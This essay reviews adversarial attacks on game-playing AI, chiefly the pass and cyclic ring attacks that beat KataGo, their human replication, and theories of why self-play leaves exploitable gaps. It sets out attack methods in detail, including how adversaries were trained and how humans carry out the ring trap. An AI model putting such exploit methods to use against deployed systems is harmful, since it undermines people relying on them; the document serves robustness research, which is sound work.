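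That stronger objection was wrong. KataGo trained under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated that the rules used in the attack, or effectively equivalent ones, accounted for between a few percent and 20% of training. One of the researchers replied that KataGo would have lost the published example games under every form of area scoring it has supported. KataGo's stones were not pass-alive, so its more forgiving version of the rules made no difference. The researchers had also turned off the settings that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. Some critics then withdrew the claim about the rules.

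The milder objection has more merit. Gleave, McLean and colleagues point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that KataGo has no information about how people play, so it is largely luck that the attack fails under human rules. But they also suggest that the weakness may have survived for years because no human opponent could use it. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu was not troubled by the weakness because the network's policy is only supposed to suggest moves for the search to check. In his tests, KataGo stopped making the losing passes with even a tiny amount of search. The pass attack exposed a real mistake under rules that KataGo had trained on, but the mistake hardly matters to anyone who uses KataGo normally.

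Another critic, quoted in the same discussion, complained that textbooks on multi-agent systems already explain that simple self-play can produce exploitable agents. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to expected the attack to fail.

### The patch and the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. This barely affected its strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version.

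The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, each player has stones that the other could capture, but whoever moves there first loses theirs, so neither should play there. If there are no useful moves elsewhere, the player should pass, which the patched KataGo often could not do. When the researchers started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it learned to set up these positions. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

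The adversary that started from random weights found a more serious weakness. It builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones that Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network rates these rings as almost invulnerable, possibly because it counts the same liberties more than once.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which plays well above the level of the best humans, it won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) with the patch and 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) without it, so the adversary was not exploiting only the patch. The adversary used 600 visits a move, and more visits did not help. Much deeper search by KataGo lowered the adversary's win rate but did not stop the attack.

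The full training run took 2,223 V100 days. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the adversary from earlier in the run:

| Computing used to train the adversary, as a share of KataGo's | Win rate against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

So the attack already worked very well with roughly half the compute that people usually quote for it. The percentages may be slightly too high, because the estimate of KataGo's training compute is a lower bound. Most of the attack's compute went to running KataGo as the opponent. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training, but towards the end KataGo was searching tens of thousands of positions before every move.

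The adversary took time to find the ring. A Go expert on the team looked at games from throughout its training. Early on, it won by exploiting various small miscounts, with no consistent plan that the expert could see. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties and failing to capture the stones around them when it could. This beat KataGo without search but almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The expert suspects that the capture came so soon after KataGo's mistake that a short search was enough to detect it.

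From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used rings. Near 500 million steps, it began to set traps in which KataGo's last chance to escape came several moves before the capture. From then on, it also beat KataGo when KataGo used search.

As the attack developed, it worked less well against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. The expert doubted that this network was any better at recognizing the danger. It seemed to play many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A stronger player skips such moves, which left its group vulnerable in these games.

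### A typical game

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert, is ranked 6 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. He analyzed in detail one game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits.

The adversary plays poor moves from the start. According to *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9, and a human in a high-level match would also have a large advantage in that position. On move 20, the adversary starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. This group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores many of the adversary's moves there.

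On move 74 the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left, which have connected into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a straightforward move and still win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might find that move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary's move 189 closes the trap, and KataGo cannot recover, though the game continues for another 109 moves.

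In most of the games that the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until very late, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's home page, notes that the game may have been lost for many moves by then. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. The adversary's estimate changes more slowly and is less confident.

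The games are rarely close because the adversary gives up so much of the board to set its trap. *Cyclic attack* lists a sample of ten games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it failed to capture the ring when it could have done so immediately or on its next turn. One reason was that its search assumed a KataGo without search, which would not detect the threat, so delaying the capture looked safe. In the other six, KataGo broke out or connected the ring to another group. That might mean that KataGo had detected the threat, but Pelrine thought the same moves would also be expected from an engine finishing off an easy win.

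### Amateurs beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, was the novice on the team who beat the adversary. He won both of his games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. According to *Human games*, he beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

A larger test had a similar result. For a month, the researchers let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and finished at a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from around 30 for a beginner down to 1, followed by the stronger dan ranks, so 17 kyu is a novice's level.

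Neither test was entirely fair to the adversary, because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo, but a strong Go player would not need a model of a novice to beat one. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of the human opponents would have made much difference. An adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network did badly even against some earlier KataGo networks, which suggests that its success depends on how a particular opponent plays.

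### Other engines and human attackers

The researchers next played the cyclic adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which both use AlphaZero's method. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These low win rates are still notable because even the best humans almost never beat either engine at this level. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo, using the same amount of search, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary's search also still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's, so its win rates are only a lower bound on how vulnerable the two engines are.

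Pelrine's own games support that reading. He studied the adversary's games until he could carry out the attack without computer help during play. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it had 4,096 visits. Leela Zero had about ten times as much search in its games against the adversary, so the two win rates aren't directly comparable, but Pelrine also won a game in which it had 100,000 visits. Leela Zero seems to have much the same weakness as KataGo, and a person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent better than the adversary could.

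Pelrine played the attack by placing a group where the engine would surround it, surrounding the engine's ring of stones in turn, and making its capture certain before the engine noticed and defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, so its mistake was failing to rescue the ring later. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned after move 210. Wu had trained this KataGo network for a tournament. It was newer than the one the adversary trained against and should have been at least as strong.

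On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research and the strongest bot available on the server at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then let the same bot start with three, five and finally nine handicap stones on the board, and he won every time. A professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot already had stones all around the place where Pelrine wanted to build his inner group, and his encirclement was full of holes. The bot could have lived inside the encirclement or captured some of the stones forming it, but it did neither.

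On 18 February 2023, a Go forum thread called *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) linked to a Financial Times report that described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art. Since people can learn the attack and it works on engines from several developers, it is clearly more than a memorised sequence of moves or a bug in KataGo's code. Nobody reports how weak a player can be and still use it successfully, but Pelrine is a very strong amateur, and an attacker has to avoid falling hopelessly behind in the rest of the game.

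In work published in 2022, Timbers and colleagues had independently found that a trained adversary could beat a private replica of AlphaZero at Go. Their method was very similar to victim-play. The adversary's search also used the victim's policy, and the victim gradually received more search. According to Wang and colleagues, this adversary won 90% of its games against the replica with no search and 65% against the replica with 800 visits.

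The significance of the second figure depends on how strong the replica was, and it had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of other engines, with results ranging from about the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. KataGo with 4,096 visits is far stronger. Gleave and colleagues see the two results together as strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. The results at least make it unlikely that the vulnerability is peculiar to KataGo, but the two engines are too similar for the results to show which part of the design causes it.

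The adversary's 97% win rate is for KataGo's strongest network in 2022. In mid-December of that year, KataGo's developers added some positions from the cyclic attack to its training. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a new network without search, and none of 400 against the same network with search. But Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, trained new versions of the attack that beat the retrained networks in many games.

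## The view that stronger play leaves fewer gaps

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. That expectation reflects the view that gaps come from unfinished training and that more self-play should find and remove them. On this view, stronger agents have fewer gaps, so making an agent stronger still should remove the ones that remain.

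### What the proofs promise

Some mathematics supports this view. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, a procedure in which two players play the same game repeatedly. Before each round, each player averages the opponent's past play and chooses the best response to that average. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, so the exploitability of those averages shrinks to zero.

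For example, suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both start with rock, then always play a best response to the other's record so far. Both play paper in the second and third rounds, after which scissors does as well as paper against that record. If the players switch whenever there is a tie, they then play scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. After 12 rounds, each has played rock four times, paper five times and scissors three times, and a best response to that mixture earns 1/12 of a point per game. After t rounds it earns 1/t, so after 1,000 rounds almost nothing is left to exploit.

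If each player responds only to the opponent's latest move, both cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every one of these strategies loses every game to its best response, even though each beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress.

In 2015 Johannes Heinrich and colleagues extended fictitious play to games that unfold over many moves, such as poker. Their version allows approximate best responses, as long as the errors shrink to zero over time. Engines like KataGo still break most of the conditions:

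| What the proofs require | What happens in KataGo's training |
|---|---|
| Two players with directly opposed interests | Go meets this condition |
| Each new strategy responds to the average of all earlier ones | Both sides of a game use the same recent network |
| Each new strategy is a best response across the whole game, or gets ever closer to one | Each round of training moves the network a little towards the results of its own search |
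| A strategy can hold a separate choice for every situation | The network has a limited number of weights and generalises from positions it has seen |
| The result holds for the average strategy, after unlimited time | People use a single network from a finite training run |

The third condition probably matters most here. A best response takes advantage of the opponent's worst mistake, wherever it occurs in the game, but a round of self-play mostly improves on moves the agent already considers.

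A defender of the view can reply that training doesn't have to meet the conditions exactly. OpenAI Five played some of its games against older versions of itself, which is a step towards responding to their average. A larger network can store more distinctions and a deeper search finds better replies, so more computing should bring training closer to the conditions. This is plausible, but the proofs don't establish how close an engine has come after a given amount of ordinary training. An engine could satisfy every condition better than its predecessor and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that exploits a remaining gap.

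### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer a different reason for optimism, based on the games themselves. They apply their argument to Go, chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2, among others.

The strategies for a game can be pictured as a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Height represents strength, and width represents how much non-transitivity there is among strategies of roughly that strength. Players at the bottom lose to almost everyone, which leaves little room for cycles. Players in the middle have many different styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. Players near the top make few mistakes, so a peculiar style has less to exploit and the better player usually wins.

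The middle can be extremely wide because, as Czarnecki and colleagues show, games with many steps contain very long cycles. For example, players could use harmless early moves to send each other a code, then look up the two codes in a table that determines which of them resigns. With n either-or choices, a player can send 2^n different codes, and the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long cycle. Strong players wouldn't resign a good position because of a code, so cycles like this don't occur among them.

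If real games have this shape, self-play may cycle early on, when agents are in the wide part. Czarnecki and colleagues see this as a reason to train with a varied population of agents. Once an agent gets past the middle, it should be able to improve fairly steadily. Wang and colleagues take the argument to imply that results involving an engine as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive.

Their adversary is hard to fit into this picture, since it beats KataGo but loses to a novice. The top must eventually narrow to a tip, because a perfect player has no weaknesses to exploit, and a defender might say that KataGo is further from that tip than people thought. But KataGo is far better than the best humans, so if it is still in the wide part, superhuman strength doesn't show that a player has left it.

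Another possible reply is that the picture describes typical opponents. Someone who picked novice-level strategies at random would probably never find one that beats KataGo, but the adversary's training selected only for the ability to beat KataGo. This seems to me the best way to reconcile the two findings, but it gives up much of the original hope, because play among strong agents can be almost perfectly transitive even when there is a weak strategy that beats them and that a targeted search could find.

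KataGo's history also counts against the simplest version of the view, that training only removes gaps. The finished cyclic adversary did badly against one of the earliest networks. An early version of the adversary could beat that network but did badly against the later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks at different stages of training have different weaknesses.

### Agents that became harder to exploit

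The public played OpenAI Five for three days in 2019 in an event called the Arena, which OpenAI saw as evidence for the optimistic view. Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-coded bots. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that future systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert".

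The comparison with hand-programmed bots is fair, but those bots are easy to exploit. They respond to the same trick in the same way every time, and players of most video games learn to take advantage of that. OpenAI Five was clearly better. The larger conclusion depends on how well people can find exploits in three days, and people had played against KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. The Arena had no trained adversary, so its players could have missed a similar weakness.

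A more direct test is to train adversaries against an agent at different stages of its development. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues did this in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game once popular on Wall Street. Each player holds a private hand of digits, and players take turns either bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. The researchers trained an agent called Solly by self-play on small versions of the game. Over 300 hands, it did about as well as people who had played for high stakes in the 1980s and 1990s.

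They then froze Solly at various points in its training and trained a small network to exploit each version. In the three-player game, this network took one seat and copies of Solly took the other two. It won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better.

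The view predicts this decline, but the decline starts from an agent that had barely begun to learn, which almost any opponent could exploit. The later versions still lost a quarter of a unit per round, and Dewey and colleagues note that a better exploiter might have won more. In the two-player game, the exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly.

The results also don't match the theory very neatly. Solly's training method has a convergence guarantee for two players but none for three or more. Yet the reported decline is for the three-player game, and the two-player agent remained exploitable.

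### How much search helps

Search offers another way to test the view, because it makes an engine stronger without changing its network. Wang and colleagues ran the original cyclic adversary against the same KataGo network with increasing numbers of visits:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
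| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These games used KataGo without the patch against early passing.

More search clearly helps. The drop from 97% to 82% is too large to be chance, though the further drop to 72% could be, since there were only 50 games at each of the highest settings. But KataGo needed roughly 2,400 times as much search to go from losing almost every game to losing about seven in ten. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals.

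If every further tenfold increase in visits cut the adversary's win rate by another ten percentage points, KataGo would need about a billion visits, or more than four days per move, to win half its games against it. This is a rough extrapolation from a few data points, and the trend could easily change.

The test conditions may have weakened both sides. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's largest searches across as many as 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make an engine weaker for the same number of visits. The adversary had never trained against KataGo with more than 131,072 visits, and its own search modeled KataGo as playing without search. An adversary prepared for such deep searches might have done better. Wang and colleagues consider search a useful way to make an engine more robust, but not enough by itself.

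### What "superhuman" means

The attack started an argument about whether KataGo should count as superhuman. A LessWrong post argued that there are probably no superhuman Go engines, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. The post originally described Go as "unsolved". Some commenters objected that solving a game means working out perfect play, which nobody had done for Go.

The case against calling KataGo superhuman is that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. If a person beat the world champion that often, few people would still call the champion the better player.

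The usual reply is that KataGo is superhuman on average. One commenter on the post cited an estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is at least 500 Elo points ahead of the best human. A 500-point gap means the human should win about one game in twenty. The commenter called the 100,000-visit version that Pelrine beat "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

Another commenter questioned how much credit Pelrine deserved, since the strategy came from an expensive training run. The commenter imagined someone querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times until a program found a way to win, and asked whether that person would really have beaten Carlsen. Others replied that chess players already use computers to look for flaws in their opponents' favourite openings. One added that Carlsen would probably have an answer ready.

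Much of the disagreement arises because a frozen network doesn't learn from its losses. A champion who lost to a strange trick would study the game and stop falling for it. The network makes the same mistake the next day, so an opponent who finds one such trick can win hundreds of games with it. KataGo in 2022 was superhuman in the sense that it would beat any human who played ordinary good Go, but a human could still beat it by playing differently. That level of play is enough for someone who uses KataGo to analyse games, but the remaining weakness matters when an opponent has time to study the engine.

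### The 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it. Shin had a large head start. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the best engines on even terms, so the organisers chose a handicap and time limits that would give both sides roughly equal chances.

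Shin began each game with two handicap stones. According to the Yangcheng Evening News report *Korean 9-Dan Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, Segye Ilbo reported in *Ten Years After Lee Sedol, Even Shin Jin-seo Cannot Pass the AI Wall* (2026). In the second, he chose a long opening sequence called the flying dagger, which settles a large part of the board early and leaves an engine less room to catch up. KataGo recovered in the middle of the game, and Shin thought he had lost, but he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *World Number One Comes Back to Beat the AI KataGo* (2026) describes it as a calm contest over territory with little fighting.

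None of these reports mentions a ring or any other known exploit. The flying dagger comes closest, because it used to be a weak point for Go engines. One of the researchers behind the cyclic attack mentioned it in the LessWrong discussion as a weakness for which developers had already made countermeasures. The Yangcheng Evening News presents the flying dagger as a way to protect a lead.

The scores also suggest ordinary play. KataGo estimated that Shin was 18.5 points ahead at the start of the third game, so it made up about 7 points before losing. If Shin started the second game with the same lead, KataGo made up about 14. It was outplaying Shin in both games, but they ended before it could catch up.

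The best player in the world, playing good Go, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo. Pelrine, a strong amateur, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won by using the ring attack. The comparison is inexact because the two versions of KataGo were different, and by 2026 its training had included ring positions for more than three years. Still, it shows that an engine's strength in normal play can be a poor predictor of how it plays in its worst games.

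### The rate of failures and the worst failure

The view that stronger play leaves fewer gaps combines two claims. One is that a stronger agent fails less often. The other is that strength limits how bad the worst failure can be, so that beyond some level no opponent can reliably make the agent lose from a winning position.

There is good evidence for the first claim when opponents are not looking for a particular agent's weaknesses. Stronger engines win more matches, which is what a rating measures. The search results also support the claim for an opponent that exploits a weakness, since the same adversary won less often as KataGo searched more. But a failure rate depends on who chooses the games. A weakness that came up in one ordinary game in 10,000 would hardly affect an engine's rating, yet an attacker who knew how to reach it could win almost every time.

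Researchers could settle the first claim for attackers as well by training a new adversary, with the same budget, against each of a series of networks from a single training run. Dewey and colleagues did something close to this in a small game. KataGo's published networks would allow the same test in Go, but the cyclic adversary faced them one after another, so its results against later networks partly depend on what it learned from earlier ones. If new adversaries needed a growing share of the victim's training compute to win, that would strongly support the view. A flat or falling share would suggest that extra strength does little to prevent attacks from succeeding.

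The second claim is false for KataGo as it was in 2022. Even with ten million visits per move, it lost most of its games to an opponent that novices can beat. A stronger engine might still be safe, and one exploit against one engine cannot rule that out. In games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response, researchers could check whether the worst loss shrinks steadily as an agent improves, or whether some very strong agents remain highly exploitable. Full-size Go is far too large for that check. A proof covering every legal line of play would settle the matter for Go, but without one, the best evidence would be a long series of failed attacks by adversaries with larger budgets and more varied methods than those that have already succeeded.

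## The view that self-play does not visit the positions where it fails

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo with moves that KataGo would never choose for itself. In the coverage view, this is the main clue to why KataGo loses. Coverage is the range of situations that come up often enough in training for the agent to learn from them. In self-play, both sides pick moves that the same network rates highly, so their games stay among positions that two strong, similar players would reach. The agent may badly misjudge other positions, and training does very little to correct this. An adversary wins by steering the game into those positions.

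On this view, even a large amount of self-play is not very reassuring. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, and OpenAI still needed the Arena to find out how exploitable it was.

### What a rare mistake costs

Suppose a certain class of position arises once in 100,000 self-play games, and the agent always loses from it when a better player would win. Correcting the mistake would raise the agent's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of an Elo point. An ordinary test match would not reveal a difference this small, because it takes about 2.5 billion games to reduce the standard error to that size.

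Ten million self-play games contain about 100 examples of the class. Each has a single result, and they are scattered over a training run in which the network keeps changing. Training reduces the average error over all the games, so these 100 have very little effect on what the network learns.

Now suppose an opponent can force a position from this class in 90% of its games. That opponent wins at least 90% of its games. The agent makes the same mistake as before, but 90,000 times as often.

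The assumption that the agent always loses favors self-play, because the agent's opponent is a copy with the same network and may also overlook the winning plan. If the opponent carries out the plan in only one game in ten, ten of the 100 examples are losses and the other 90 reinforce the mistake.

The argument depends on whether the opponent can force the kind of position that the agent misjudges. Many strange positions arise only if both players cooperate, and an agent that avoids them loses nothing by misjudging them. KataGo had to connect its own stones into a ring before the adversary could capture them, so the attack worked only because the adversary could lure KataGo into forming the ring.

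### How rare the rings were

If the coverage view is right, rings like those in the cyclic attack should have been rare in KataGo's self-play. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for another reason probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common and cause no trouble.

The estimate is a guess that relies on human play. Wu pointed out that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional tournaments, and that Go commentators usually treat it as news. KataGo's self-play could easily differ from professional play, especially early in training, when its networks were weak. Wu's other evidence comes from KataGo's training, after its developers began using positions with rings to start a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. Within two months, the network's predictions for many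 such positions had changed dramatically. Wu inferred that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games.

A rate of 0.1% would be a hundred times the rate in the worked example, and 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million games would then have had large rings. Even if KataGo had misplayed every one, its win rate would have fallen by at most 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.7 Elo points. So the incentive to fix the mistake was tiny at any rate Wu considers likely. But a lack of examples is a more plausible explanation if there were 570 than if there were 57,000, and a count of the rings in KataGo's self-play records would be better evidence than an estimate.

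### What the data have to contain

Research on offline learning addresses a more precise version of this question, which is what a fixed set of recorded games must contain for a learner to find an equilibrium strategy without playing new games.

In a one-player problem, it is enough for the records to cover the best strategy. Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that in a two-player zero-sum game, the records must also cover every situation that can arise when one player follows the equilibrium strategy and the other plays any strategy at all. This condition is now usually called unilateral coverage.

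Their proof uses two tiny games. In each, the players choose at the same time, and the second player pays the first the amount shown:

| First player | Second player | In the records? | Payment in game 1 | Payment in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top | Right | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bottom | Right | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bottom | Left | No | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is Top and Left. If the first player switched to Bottom, the payment would fall from 0.25 to 0. If the second player switched to Right, it would rise to 0.50. In game 2, the equilibrium is Bottom and Right. The first player would lose 0.25 by switching to Top, and the second would pay 1 instead of 0.75 by switching to Left.

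The records include each game's equilibrium and all but one of the deviations from it. They are identical for both games, so no learner can tell which game it is playing, however many records it has. The best it can do is mix each player's two actions equally. Best responses to that mixture gain a total of 0.25 across the two seats in either game. Two equilibrium players would never produce the missing combination, but its payoff determines which equilibrium is right.

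Cui and Du note that the same example works when players take turns, as they do in Go. They also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. Their upper limit on their algorithm's error is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded games and C is the largest ratio between how often a deviation leads to some situation and how often the records include it. Suppose an opponent could bring about the rare class from the earlier example in 90% of games even against perfect play. C would then be at least 90,000, and the learner would need about 90,000 times as many games for the same guarantee as with a C of 1. Because the guarantee is only an upper limit, a learner might do much better in practice.

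*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, gives a similar condition for learners that generalise between situations with shared features. Later work applies the condition more widely. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as necessary and sufficient even in games that are not zero-sum, and *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games where players have private information. Most of these algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about situations with few records. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) removes this pessimism but still requires unilateral coverage.

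*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that the condition is circular, because checking whether the data cover the deviations from an equilibrium requires already knowing the equilibrium. Nobody knows an equilibrium for Go, so nobody can check the condition there.

Unlike an offline learner, KataGo keeps playing new games, and it knows the rules, so it can work out the consequences of moves it has never tried. The theorems therefore don't prove that self-play must leave gaps, but they do show that a record of excellent games can lack information a player needs. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, which tries only a few of the deviations that an adversary could.

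The problem is clearest for a learner that only imitates. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that in some zero-sum games, a learner can still be highly exploitable even if it has unlimited records of equilibrium play and knows how every action changes the situation. It can copy the equilibrium players perfectly in the situations they visited, but it has to guess in the others, and an opponent can steer the game into those. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) found in *Matching Multiple Experts* that a perfect copy is safe if the equilibrium players visit every situation in the game, but has no useful guarantee if they leave some out.

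Freihaut and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the learner can query the expert in any situation it reaches. One of their algorithms trains an opponent to steer towards situations where the learner and the expert differ most. This removes the need for coverage, but to guarantee half the error, the learner needs up to 256 times as many queries, whereas plain imitation with good coverage needs four times as many records. In a test game they designed to have no coverage, imitation failed, but their algorithm still made the learner less exploitable.

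### Evidence from simulated sports

Some years before the attack on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that controlled simulated humanoid robots (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019). They trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, while the victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

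The researchers then hid the blocker's real position from the runner and showed it a typical starting position instead. The runner beat the adversary in 99% of these games, although it did worse against a normal blocker. So the runner had lost to the adversary because of what it observed.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then measured how likely the activations from other games were under that model. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. This fits the coverage view well, since it suggests the adversary put the network into states that normal opponents rarely produced.

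The attack was much less effective in a sumo game between four-legged robots than in one between humanoids. A humanoid adversary controls 24 of the numbers that its victim observes, and a four-legged one 15. More numbers allow more combinations that training never covered, which could explain the difference. But a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

A trained adversary usually finds one way to win and repeats it. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that looks for many different failures at once by searching for starting positions from which an agent plays badly. The researchers tried it on TiZero, which had learned eleven-a-side simulated football in 45 days of training that included self-play.

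MADRID describes a starting position by the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. TiZero first plays a copy of itself from that position. A weaker agent then plays as one of the teams from the same position, and if it does better than TiZero did, TiZero must have made a mistake. The weaker agents were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three bots that came with the game. For each weaker agent and each of 160 areas of the pitch, MADRID keeps the position where the weaker agent improved most on TiZero's result, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and tests the new position.

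TiZero did slightly better on average than the weaker agents from random starting positions, but a weaker agent did better than TiZero from about 90% of the positions that MADRID found. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. In one example, an opponent running slowly with the ball got past three of its defenders and scored.

The 90% figure describes positions that a search selected for TiZero's mistakes, so it does not mean that TiZero goes wrong in most situations. Each score averaged only four trials of a game with a lot of chance, and a search that keeps the highest scores will keep some lucky ones. MADRID also placed the players directly, so it is unclear how many of these positions an opponent could bring about in a match. But the search found serious mistakes all over the pitch, which TiZero's average from random positions did not reveal.

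### Exploring on purpose

Designers know that self-play can become too narrow, so they add variety, most simply by making some moves random. In chess training games, AlphaZero picks each of the first 30 moves at random, favouring those its search examined most (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023, *Diversifying AI*). OpenAI Five received a small bonus in training for keeping its choices unpredictable. Berner and colleagues found that a smaller bonus slowed early learning because the agent explored less, and that a larger one did much more harm because its actions became too random.

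Random moves rarely form a plan. If an exploit takes ten particular moves and the agent makes each of them 10% of the time while exploring, it will make all ten about once in ten billion games. KataGo's training had 57 million. The ring attack is more flexible, because many different moves can produce a ring. But in the game that Pelrine analysed, the trap took about 170 moves to build, which is a very long plan to find by accident.

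Another approach is to vary the game itself, for example by randomising a unit's health or speed in Dota 2. A hero with extra health survives in places where it would normally die, so the agent learns what can happen there. OpenAI varied several parts of the training environment, including which lanes the heroes were assigned to. Berner and colleagues compared training with and without random lane assignments and found little benefit. Their other comparisons measured skill ratings. If this one did too, it doesn't show whether random lane assignments made the agent harder to exploit.

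KataGo trained under varied rules and had plenty of experience with those used in the pass attack, but the attack still worked. KataGo had apparently played very little against opponents who left hopeless stones all over its territory and then passed.

Older opponents add variety too. OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself, partly to avoid forgetting how to beat them. Each past version had a score that determined how often it was chosen, and the score fell whenever the current agent won. This concentrates training on opponents that are still a challenge, so the agent seldom meets weak players with odd habits unless those habits beat it.

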